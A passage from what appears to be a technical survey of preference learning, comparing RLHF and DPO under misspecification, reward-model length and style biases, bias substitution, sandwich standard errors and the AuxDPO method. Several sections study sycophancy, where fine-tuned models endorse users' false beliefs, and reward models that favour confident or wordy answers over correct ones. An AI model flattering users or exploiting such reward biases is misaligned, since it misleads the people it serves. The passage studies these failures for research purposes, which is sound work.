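To compare this with RLHF, suppose the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, and that 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are correct. RLHF gives length a coefficient of $2\times(0.8-0.2)=1.2$ at every β. DPO's coefficient differs because of the logistic curve. When preferences are weak, DPO reduces to least squares, as before, and both methods give length a coefficient of 0.6 times the value of correctness.

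This distortion can be useful. With β = 0.1, both methods write long answers almost every time, which raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. The target policy would be correct almost every time and would write long answers only 80% of the time. The distortion would be harmful on a new set of questions where 80% of short answers and 20% of long ones are correct, because a policy that always writes long answers would be right only 20% of the time.

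### Illustration: two contexts that look the same

Now suppose users state a belief and the model can either agree with them or correct them. In 70% of prompts the user is right, and agreeing has a reward 2 higher than correcting. In the other 30% the user is wrong, and correcting has a reward 2 higher than agreeing. No policy in the class can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Agreement wins $0.7\times0.881+0.3\times0.119=65.2\%$ of comparisons, so DPO gives it a coefficient of 0.63 in both contexts. RLHF gives it a coefficient of $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$. Both methods preserve the average preference for agreement, though DPO weakens it, and both lose its dependence on whether the user is right. If the reference policy agrees half the time and β = 0.1, the DPO policy endorses 99.8% of false beliefs, even though raters consistently preferred to see them corrected.

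All raters here want the same thing in each context, although the arithmetic would be the same if 30% of them disagreed with the rest. The context-dependent behaviour is lost because no policy in this class can vary its answer with the context, not because the reverse KL is mode-seeking.

### Whether misspecification explains sycophancy

Real language models tend to endorse users' false beliefs, a failure known as sycophancy that often worsens after preference fine-tuning. The illustration shows one possible cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes another that requires no restriction on the reward or policy class.

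They start with a learned reward $r$ and allow every policy. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the change in the rate of endorsement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}A-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}A=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $r$. For large β, this is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)/\beta$, so endorsement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. A restricted log-linear policy with $A$ among its features would change by the same amount to first order, so an increase in sycophancy doesn't reveal whether the policy class is too small.

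With a smaller β, the best few responses matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which lowering β turns an increase in agreement into a decrease. For example, suppose the reference policy agrees half the time, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, and 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 while the other 5% have a reward of 10. At β = 10, agreement rises slightly, to 50.4%. At β = 1, it falls to about 0.2%.

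They then trace the learned reward back to the raters, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can take any form. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. A lean towards agreement among raters is therefore enough to make the model more sycophantic. Raters may lean this way because they find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

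Shapira and colleagues also give a counterexample in which no single reward fits the preferences. Responses $a$ and $b$ agree with the user's mistake, while $c$ and $d$ correct it. The reference policy produces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, respectively.

| Pair | Raters preferring the agreeing response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a and d | 12.6% | −1.94 |
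| b and c | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b and d | 98.0% | +3.89 |

The fitted reward gives agreeing responses an average 0.066 lower than corrections, even though the average log-odds of agreement winning, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is +0.316. This is because the balance condition requires the reward to predict the right number of wins, and agreeing responses win only 48.4% of these comparisons. The log-odds of that win rate is −0.065, almost the same as the fitted gap. The average log-odds is positive only because $b$ beats $d$ so decisively.

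In this example, misspecification changes the direction of the effect, making the learned reward less favourable to sycophancy than the average log-odds suggests. The preferences are invented, and the misspecification comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption, not from a small model class. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the average log-odds still correctly predicts the direction when it is large compared with the model's average error on these pairs.

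One study generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. For 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of $N$ samples made sycophancy more common as $N$ grew, and on the rest it became less common. The study used different system instructions to generate the two groups and did not control for length, so some of the score gap may reflect style.

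The proportion of affected prompts was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. If limited capacity were the main cause, the larger models would probably have done better, but the models also differed in architecture and training data. The experiments therefore don't rule out misspecification, but they don't establish it either, since rater bias would be enough to explain the results.

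### Length bias in current reward models

Length bias is the closest real counterpart to the first illustration. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which raters chose the longer response 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. Even a mild preference can have a large effect on a policy. If longer responses win 60% of comparisons and nothing else matters, length has a coefficient of 0.41. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of a long response by about 58. A perfectly flexible policy would show the same increase, so exaggerated length alone is not a sign of misspecification.

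Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model was 87.6% accurate when the right answer was more elaborate, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. To reduce this dependence on style, they reweighted the training pairs, swapping the labels of about 5% of them, and retrained the model.

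| Domain | Training | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat | Reweighted | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code | Original | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Code | Reweighted | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |

On chat, the reweighted model depended much less on style and judged pairs matched for style slightly better. The network could therefore express a less biased reward, so the original bias must have come from the data or the training. The results on code look more like the illustration. The model could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code when the styles matched, and it seems to have relied on style instead. But the cause could be too little training on code, rather than a model class that contains no reward that recognises correct code.

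Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared each wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordier version of that correct answer. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the concise correct answer no more often than chance, but usually chose the wordy one. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

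Removing the direction in the model's final features that separates wordy from concise answers reduced both kinds of bias without lowering accuracy on concise answers. For a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of its final features, removing a direction is equivalent to changing the weights. The less biased reward was therefore already in the class, and misspecification did not force the model to be biased. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to remove this way. The class may still contain a better reward, because the method adjusts only a few directions in the last layer.

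Other measurements of length bias also vary in size and direction. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest response 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models as judges on pairs of answers in which one had been padded out. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. This variation suggests that training has a large influence on length bias.

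### What happens when developers suppress one bias

If a reward model can no longer use length, correlated features it can still use, such as bullet points, may take over part of length's coefficient. Length took over from correctness in the same way in the first illustration. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies a related effect that occurs even when every policy is available.

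Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty for each token from the score given by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They compared no penalty with two penalty strengths, using four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
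| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because expressing doubt takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The penalty may also have reduced trivia accuracy more directly by leaving the model fewer words to work out an answer.

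Removing length from the reward can change how confident the policy's answers are, even when the reward's coefficient on confidence stays the same. In a simple model, the features are normally distributed with unit variance under the reference policy, the reward gives length a coefficient of $a$, and length has a correlation of ρ with confidence. Removing length from the reward then changes the policy's average confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$. If longer answers tend to be less confident, say with ρ = −0.5, and $a$ and β are both 1, confidence rises by half a standard deviation because the policy no longer moves towards long, hedged answers. If longer answers also tend to be more correct, correctness falls for the same reason.

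The calculation allows any policy, so substitution can occur without a restricted policy class. The learned reward differs from the true one, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is due to the raters, the data or the reward class.

Substitution is easy to miss because developers usually evaluate a correction on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. They construct four reference policies that have identical evaluation data but lead to different outcomes after training. Developers can tell these outcomes apart by measuring true reward and the other suspected biases in the outputs of policies trained before and after the correction. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all of this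 evidence.

One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and response length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models they tested tended to give shorter answers higher rewards after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been.

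In the training experiment, the length penalty caused no statistically significant change in sycophancy. Suppressing length could still encourage it. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and prompt.

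## How certain the estimate is: the sandwich estimator

The limits worked out so far assume unlimited comparisons. A developer with 12,000 comparisons would get a slightly different policy from another 12,000, and a standard error measures how much the estimate varies between such samples. The usual standard error formula assumes that the model is correct. The sandwich estimator drops that assumption, but it measures only the variation around the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^\dagger$, which may itself be far from the truth.

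### Where the formula comes from

Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, derives the formula in a few steps. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss on comparison $i$ at $\theta^\dagger$, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. At the fitted parameter $\hat\theta$ the average gradient is zero. Near $\theta^\dagger$ the average gradient is roughly a linear function of the parameters, so

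$$0 \approx \frac1n\sum_i g_i + H(\hat\theta-\theta^\dagger), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta^\dagger \approx -H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i g_i .$$

Because $\theta^\dagger$ minimises the expected loss, the gradients have a mean of zero. If the comparisons are independent, the central limit theorem makes their average approximately normal with variance $V/n$, where $V=\mathbb{E}[g_ig_i^\top]$. This gives

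$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,H^{-1}VH^{-1}.$$

Geyer compares $V$ to ham between two slices of bread. $H$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum, and $V$ measures how much the loss gradient varies between individual comparisons. The argument applies to any estimate found by setting a sum of terms, one per observation, to zero. Stefanski and Boos (2001) call this an M-estimator, and the loss need not be a likelihood.

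When the model is correct, $V$ equals $H$. The probabilities $p_\theta(y)$ sum to one for every θ, and differentiating that sum twice gives

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)^\top+\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)\big]=0.$$

If the data come from $p_\theta$, the first term averages to $V$ and the second to $-H$. Then $V = H$, and the sandwich reduces to the usual formula, $H^{-1}/n$, where $H$ is the Fisher information. If the data come from a distribution outside the class, $V$ and $H$ are computed by averaging over that distribution instead of $p_\theta$, and they generally differ.

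### The terms for a Bradley-Terry or DPO loss

Let $z$ be the reward difference that the model assigns to a pair, $u=\nabla_\theta z$ its gradient, and $t$ the label, which is 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. For one comparison,

$$g=-\big(t-\sigma(z)\big)\,u,\qquad \nabla^2\ell=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,uu^\top-\big(t-\sigma(z)\big)\nabla^2z .$$

For a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, $u$ is the difference between the two responses' features and the last term is zero. In DPO, $u$ is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and the last term is usually nonzero. It averages to zero if the model predicts every preference probability correctly. Otherwise it can remain in $H$, so a developer who approximates the Hessian by its first term can get the wrong standard error even with a huge dataset.

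When the reward is linear, the gap between the two matrices has a simple form. If raters prefer the first response with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, then

$$V-H=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-q)(1-2q)\,uu^\top\big].$$

Predictions that are too extreme push $V$ above $H$, and predictions that are too close to one half push it below.

### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

In the three-response example with pair weights of 1 : 10 : 1, DPO converges to $a=0.40$, which makes the best response, B, the least likely. There $H=0.2915$ and $V=0.3310$. With 12,000 comparisons, the formulas give the following results.

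| Formula | Variance per comparison | Standard error | 95% interval for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, $1/H$ | 3.43 | 0.0169 | 0.367 to 0.434 |
| Sandwich, $V/H^2$ | 3.90 | 0.0180 | 0.365 to 0.436 |
| Sandwich with fixed pair counts | 2.80 | 0.0153 | 0.371 to 0.431 |

The sandwich estimator makes the standard error only 7% larger. Every interval lies far above zero, although the best policy in the class has a negative $a$. At β = 1, the sandwich interval corresponds to a probability of 20% to 22% for B, well below the reference policy's one third. A hundred times as many comparisons would make the interval ten times narrower, but it would still be centered around the same value.

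The last row applies when the developer fixes the number of comparisons of each pair in advance, as Gopalan and colleagues assume. In that case, only the labels are random. If the pairs are random too, a sample that happens to contain extra A–B comparisons lowers $a$, which adds to the variance. A correct model doesn't have this extra variance, because the same parameter fits every pair.

Buja and colleagues show that random inputs can make a fitted slope vary even in data with no noise. If coin flips set each input to 1 or 2 for the earlier line fitted to $y=x^2$, the slope from 100 observations has a standard error of 0.032, although every $y$ is exact. The slope varies because the number of 1s and 2s varies, and with exactly 50 of each it would always be 1.8. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.040, so it can also overestimate the error. In the Los Angeles homelessness data,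 the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones.

### Comparisons from the same annotator

The calculation above treats comparisons as independent. Labels from one annotator share that person's leanings, and labels on one prompt share its quirks. The standard correction adds up the gradients within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

$$V_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1n\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}g_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in c}g_i\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

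*CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents by votes, clusters on the judge because one judge casts many votes. Users submit each task only once, so clustering on the task would put a single vote in each cluster and change nothing. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language-model judges, instead clusters on the pair.

The choice can matter far more than misspecification. If each annotator labels $m$ comparisons and any two of that annotator's gradients have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's HH dataset, or about 2,370 each. With that many per person, a correlation of only 0.01 would make the standard error five times as large. In Chatbot Arena's own data, which average 2.7 votes per user, the same correlation would add less than 1% to the standard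 error if users voted equally often.

A small number of clusters creates another problem. *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* (Hansen, 2025) proves that, for linear regression, conventional cluster-robust standard errors can be far too small, and that in the worst case their confidence intervals have zero coverage. Hansen's jackknife estimates the variance by refitting the model without one cluster at a time, and is never biased downwards.

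### Testing whether the two matrices agree

White's information matrix test checks the model by testing whether $V$ and $H$ are equal. It estimates both matrices and checks whether their entries differ by more than sampling noise would produce. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, note that the original test needs very large samples. Their generalised version simulates new datasets from the fitted model to find how much the differences should vary, and also covers clustered data.

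In the 1 : 10 : 1 example with 12,000 comparisons, $V-H$ would be more than 20 of its standard errors from zero. The test would therefore easily reject the model, even though the standard error of $a$ changes by only 7%.

This test does not detect every error. At weights of 1 : 3.65 : 1, DPO returns the reference policy and predicts a 50% preference on every pair. The factor $1-2q$ is then zero, so $V$ and $H$ agree exactly and the test misses the problem however much data there is. The same happens with the balanced cycle of three responses, where the fitted reward is constant. King and Roberts warn that no single comparison of standard errors detects every kind of misspecification. A developer could catch both failures by comparing predicted and observed win rates on each pair, but only if raters had compared the same pairs, or recognisably similar ones, many times.

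### Whether the standard error is worth having

Freedman (2009), in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, argues that the correction is rarely useful. If the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but it does not address bias, and the parameter is probably meaningless except as a descriptive statistic. The three-response example illustrates this objection well because the interval is valid for $\theta^\dagger$ but useless as a guide to what raters want.

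King and Roberts treat a gap between the usual and robust standard errors as a sign of a problem with the model, and advise researchers to revise the model until the gap closes. They add that a robust standard error for one coefficient does not correct other quantities computed from the model. For example, a regression might estimate a coefficient for a party's vote share correctly and still give the wrong probability that the party wins. Gelman (2017), in *A debate about robust standard errors*, similarly prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly.

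Buja and colleagues reply that a fitted quantity can be a legitimate target even when the model is wrong. They define a regression slope as the slope of the best linear approximation to the data's distribution. This slope exists whether or not the relationship is linear, and the sandwich estimator gives a valid standard error for it. They accept that when the relationship is not linear, the slope has to be reinterpreted, because it depends on how the inputs are distributed.

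For preference learning, the reply is convincing only if someone has chosen the projection deliberately. A leaderboard that weights all pairs equally ranks models by average win rate, which is useful even if no single set of scores explains the votes. Freedman's objection is stronger for DPO in the example, because the projection depends on how often a developer happened to ask about A and C, and a user of the resulting policy has no reason to care about an average weighted that way.

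### Standard errors in preference learning

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chiang and colleagues define their target as the Bradley-Terry scores that minimise the expected loss when every pair of models has equal weight. They cite Huber and White to justify intervals that don't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold. In a replay of 213,576 votes, sandwich intervals were wider than bootstrap intervals in small samples, but they were more stable and became narrower in large ones. Chiang and colleagues adopted the sandwich intervals. A model's published rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

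In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a second preference model and knowledge of the reference policy to reduce the variance. They prove that their method lowers the variance and mean squared error of the estimated parameters when the reward or preference model is wrong, but makes no asymptotic difference when both are right. In the example, if the second model is accurate and the distribution of pairs is known, the method removes the variation due to which pairs the sample contains, and the variance per comparison falls from 3.90 to 2.80. That variation is zero when the model is correct, so removing it makes no difference. The extra terms in the loss cancel on average, so the estimate still converges to $a = 0.40$.

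Other work on reward uncertainty assumes that the model is correct. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let raters differ in how reliably they choose the better answer, and prove that the variance is the inverse Fisher information. They use the resulting intervals to test whether one answer has a higher reward than another, and to pick the candidate with the highest lower bound on its reward. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time, but the simulated preferences came from the same family as the fitted model.

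The usual formula, applied to the 1 : 10 : 1 data, would put A's reward 0.80 above B's, with a standard error of 0.034. The test would therefore favour A with very high confidence. A policy that maximised the lower bound would also choose A, because the bound accounts for sampling error but not for projection error.

### Where the theory fails for neural networks

The formula requires an invertible Hessian, but a neural network's Hessian is often singular. Some singular directions are harmless, such as the one that adds the same constant to every Bradley-Terry score. *CoArena* removes this direction from its model-based covariance matrix. With five competitors and *CoArena*'s small regularisation constant, leaving it in would add a variance of 200 to every score and make the intervals thousands of Elo points wide. The sandwich estimator doesn't require this step, because the gradients have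 no component in that direction.

A direction that leaves predictions on the training pairs unchanged but alters them elsewhere is a worse problem. A network with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons has an enormous number of these directions, because the gradients span at most 100,000 dimensions. Discarding them would treat behaviour that the data don't determine as if it were certain. If the network fits every individual label almost perfectly, the estimates of both $V$ and $H$ approach zero and their ratio means little. Liu, Lu and Sun avoid these problems by assuming that the reward is linear in a fixed number of known features and that the information matrix is invertible. A developer can do the same by analysing only the final layer of a reward model, but the result leaves out the uncertainty in all the other layers.

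A network's loss can also have many separate minima. The derivation expands the loss around one of them, so it cannot describe the chance that another sample or random seed would lead training to a different one. In the email example from the section on RLHF, a standard error computed for the formal policy would not account for the runs that end with casual emails. Repeated training on resampled data would show the variation both around a minimum and between minima, but would take much more computation. Buja and colleagues prove that in linear regression the sandwich is a limiting case of this kind of bootstrap. The derivation also starts from an average gradient of zero, which training does not reach if it stops early. Liu, Lu and Sun require enough iterations to make the optimisation error negligible compared with the sampling error.

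Adaptive data collection adds another difficulty. Chatbot Arena favours pairs for which another vote would shrink the interval most, so each choice depends on earlier votes. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing its pair. Their win-rate estimates require these probabilities to stay above a fixed positive level and to converge over time. That is feasible with 50 models, which form only 1,225 pairs. A language model can produce so many responses that most pairs have almost no chance of appearing, so their weights would be enormous. In online DPO, the changing policy also changes the pair weights, so under misspecification the pseudo-true parameter moves during training.

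### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian analysis does not avoid the problem. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and with many comparisons the likelihood dominates. Near its peak,

$$\text{posterior}(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)\Big)\quad\text{approximately},$$

which is a normal distribution with variance $H^{-1}/n$. The matrix $V$ does not appear, so the posterior has the spread of the usual formula even when the model is wrong.

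In the 1 : 10 : 1 example, a 95% credible interval would contain the pseudo-true value in about 93% of samples. If clustering made the true standard error five times as large and the likelihood did not account for it, the interval would contain that value in only about 31% of samples. The posterior can also be too wide. For the line fitted to $y=x^2$, a 95% interval would contain the limiting slope in nearly 99% of samples.

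With a single parameter, raising the likelihood to the power $H/V$, here 0.88, would correct the spread. With several parameters, $V$ and $H$ can differ by different amounts in different directions, so one power is generally not enough. A normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with the sandwich variance corrects the spread in that case too. In the three-response example, this distribution would also put almost all its probability on policies that make B the least likely response.

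## Methods that change where training converges

In the three-response example with pair weights of 1 : 10 : 1, DPO converges to $a = 0.40$, and a better standard error does not change this value. To change it, a developer has to change the training problem by giving the loss more rewards to fit, reweighting the pairs or changing the loss, relaxing the assumed link between rewards and choices, or enlarging the model class.

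### Giving the reward extra freedom

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. Training fits the policy and the offsets jointly to the raters' choices, and the developer then keeps only the policy.

With no restriction, the offsets could explain every preference by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore confines them to the null space from the analysis of two-stage RLHF, which contains the reward changes that don't affect RLHF's solution near the reference policy:

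$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; L(r_\theta+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\big]=0.$$

Here $L$ is the unlimited-data DPO loss. Near the reference policy, the true reward is the implicit reward of RLHF's solution plus a part in the null space, and this split is unique. The policy and the offsets together can therefore fit the true reward exactly, so the pair weights no longer affect the solution. Gopalan and colleagues prove that for a large enough β, AuxDPO's solution is as close as desired to RLHF's. The proof assumes unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons that link all the responses to each prompt.

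In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy, the null space contains the offsets that are equal for A and B. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. AuxDPO therefore gives $a=-0.5$ for any pair weights. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, IPO and DPOP. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty for making preferred responses less likely.

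| Method | θ, weights 1 : 10 : 1 | Expected reward | θ, equal weights | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

AuxDPO still makes C more likely than A, because the policy class is the same as before. It also reproduces the large-β approximation to RLHF's solution rather than the exact solution. At β = 1, the exact solution is −1.00, with an expected reward of 1.42. If the reference policy rarely produces B, AuxDPO wrongly makes B even rarer, as RLHF does.

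### The constraint with real data

No developer can store an offset for every possible response. The practical version gives each of the $n$ training pairs two offsets, one per response, and replaces the constraint with a penalty. Writing $\Delta r_i$ for the implicit reward of the preferred response in pair $i$ minus that of the other, the loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_i+\delta_i^w-\delta_i^l\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\delta_i^w g_i^w+\delta_i^l g_i^l\big)\Big\|^2,$$

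where $g_i^w$ and $g_i^l$ are the gradients of the reference policy's log-probabilities for the two responses.

The penalty is zero only if the $2n$ gradients, each multiplied by its offset, sum to zero. Each gradient has $d$ entries, one per trainable parameter. If $2n$ is smaller than $d$ and the gradients are linearly independent, the sum is zero only when every offset is zero, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The experiments include an 8-billion-parameter model, while UltraFeedback, the main training set, has about 680,000 responses. Even a rank-4 adapter in the last block of Llama 3.2 1B has about 53,000 parameters, while the training part of RewardBench 2 has only about 1,500 prompts. The theory needs more prompt-response pairs than parameters to get useful offsets, but the experiments have fewer.

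The implementation avoids this outcome by not enforcing the constraint exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty to one batch at a time, add a small reward for larger offsets, and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero ("the trivial solution"). The resulting offsets are not in the null space, though they may lie in directions where the gradients nearly cancel. The batch penalty is also stricter than the original constraint. With four pairs in a batch, eight gradients must cancel among themselves, whereas the theory requires cancellation only on average over all responses.

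The constraint averages over responses from the reference policy, but the penalty averages over responses in the dataset, which creates a separate difficulty. In the 1 : 10 : 1 data, A, B and C appear in the ratio 11 : 2 : 11. If the constraint uses those frequencies, it requires $11\delta_A=2\delta_B$, and every value of $a$ then has offsets that fit the preferences perfectly. For example, at $a=0.4$, the value that DPO had reached, offsets of 0.4, 2.2 and −0.2 do so. More comparisons in the same proportions would not help. To recover −0.5, the developer has to weight the responses by their probabilities under the reference policy. The same problem affects the MMLU-Pro experiments below, where the responses are the options of a multiple-choice test rather than samples from the model.

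### How AuxDPO performs on language models

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three models and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected responses. "Same" means they trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest, and "other" means they trained on UltraFeedback. The numbers are percentage changes from the original model in how often the model gives the better response a higher score.

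| Model | Method | MMLU-Pro, same | MMLU-Pro, other | RewardBench 2, same | RewardBench 2, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 57.1 | 8.2 | 56.0 | 14.3 |
| | DPOP | 61.2 | 6.1 | 62.3 | 19.9 |
| | AuxDPO | 63.3 | 14.3 | 66.7 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO | 39.6 | 6.3 | 77.2 | 14.1 |
| | DPOP | 44.2 | 4.2 | 71.2 | 18.8 |
| | AuxDPO | 45.8 | 12.5 | 86.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | DPO | 53.1 | 11.3 | 55.1 | −8.2 |
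| | DPOP | 56.7 | 17.8 | 51.0 | −6.3 |
| | AuxDPO | 61.8 | 22.2 | 65.3 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO every time, but IPO beat AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, with a gain of 14.6%. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its own answers to MMLU-Pro after the same training, it answered 39.3% correctly with AuxDPO, 32.6% with DPOP, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% for the original model. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, at 52.0% to 46.6%.

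The improvement is large, but the null-space argument may not explain it. An offset that helps to fit a pair also reduces that pair's influence on the policy, so AuxDPO may be acting as a regulariser. The strength of the penalty, λ, does seem to matter, which gives the theory some support. For Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro, the gain was 44.6% at λ = 10, 45.8% at λ = 1, 42.2% at λ = 0.1 and 39.3% at λ = 0.01, where it was no better than DPO's. The researchers chose λ = 1 because it scored best on these benchmarks, which probably inflates AuxDPO's results a little. A comparison with offsets of the same size in random directions would be more informative.

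They also varied how much of each network they trained, from a rank-4 adapter to all the weights, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was especially large for the adapter and for training only the last block. We would expect this if AuxDPO were correcting for a small policy class, but also if it were a regulariser that helps small models more. AuxDPO also needs more memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

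Even where the theory applies, AuxDPO addresses only the problem of a policy class that is too small. It still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so if no single reward fits the preferences, the offsets can't fix that and the result again depends on the pair weights.

### Reweighting the pairs

Because pair weights affect where training converges, developers can also choose them deliberately. Gopalan and colleagues treat pair frequencies as beyond the learner's control, but a developer can weight the loss on each comparison or choose which pairs to label.

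A sensible rule is to weight pairs by how often they would occur if both responses were drawn independently from the reference policy, because DPO then comes close to RLHF's solution when β is large and reward differences are small. With 1 : 10 : 1 data and a uniform reference policy, this rule divides the weight on A–C comparisons by ten, so all pairs count equally again and DPO converges to the better policy.

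Equal weights are not always right, though. In the earlier example where the reference policy had θ = 2, they lowered the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.87. The rule instead gives A–C comparisons 55 times the weight of B–C comparisons, and A–B comparisons 7 times the weight of B–C comparisons. With these weights and β = 1, the expected reward rises to 0.93, but the probability of B, the best response, falls from 1.6% to 0.7%.

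The rule is hard to apply to long responses. Most responses appear in the data only once, so a developer can't estimate how often each pair occurs by counting. If another model generated the responses, the developer could use the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but over hundreds of tokens this ratio can vary by many orders of magnitude, so a handful of comparisons would dominate the loss. Sampling new pairs from the reference policy removes the need for weights but requires new labels. Online DPO samples from the current policy instead.

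Reweighting also doesn't change the policy class, so no set of weights can make A and B both more likely than C. The weights that lead to the best policy in the class depend on the true reward, which the developer doesn't know.

### Changing the loss

Many alternatives to DPO keep its implicit rewards and change only the function that turns them into a loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) groups these methods into one family with a loss $f(z)$, where $z$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response. The logistic loss gives DPO, and $(z-1)^2$ gives IPO. Other losses from supervised learning, such as the exponential loss, give new methods.

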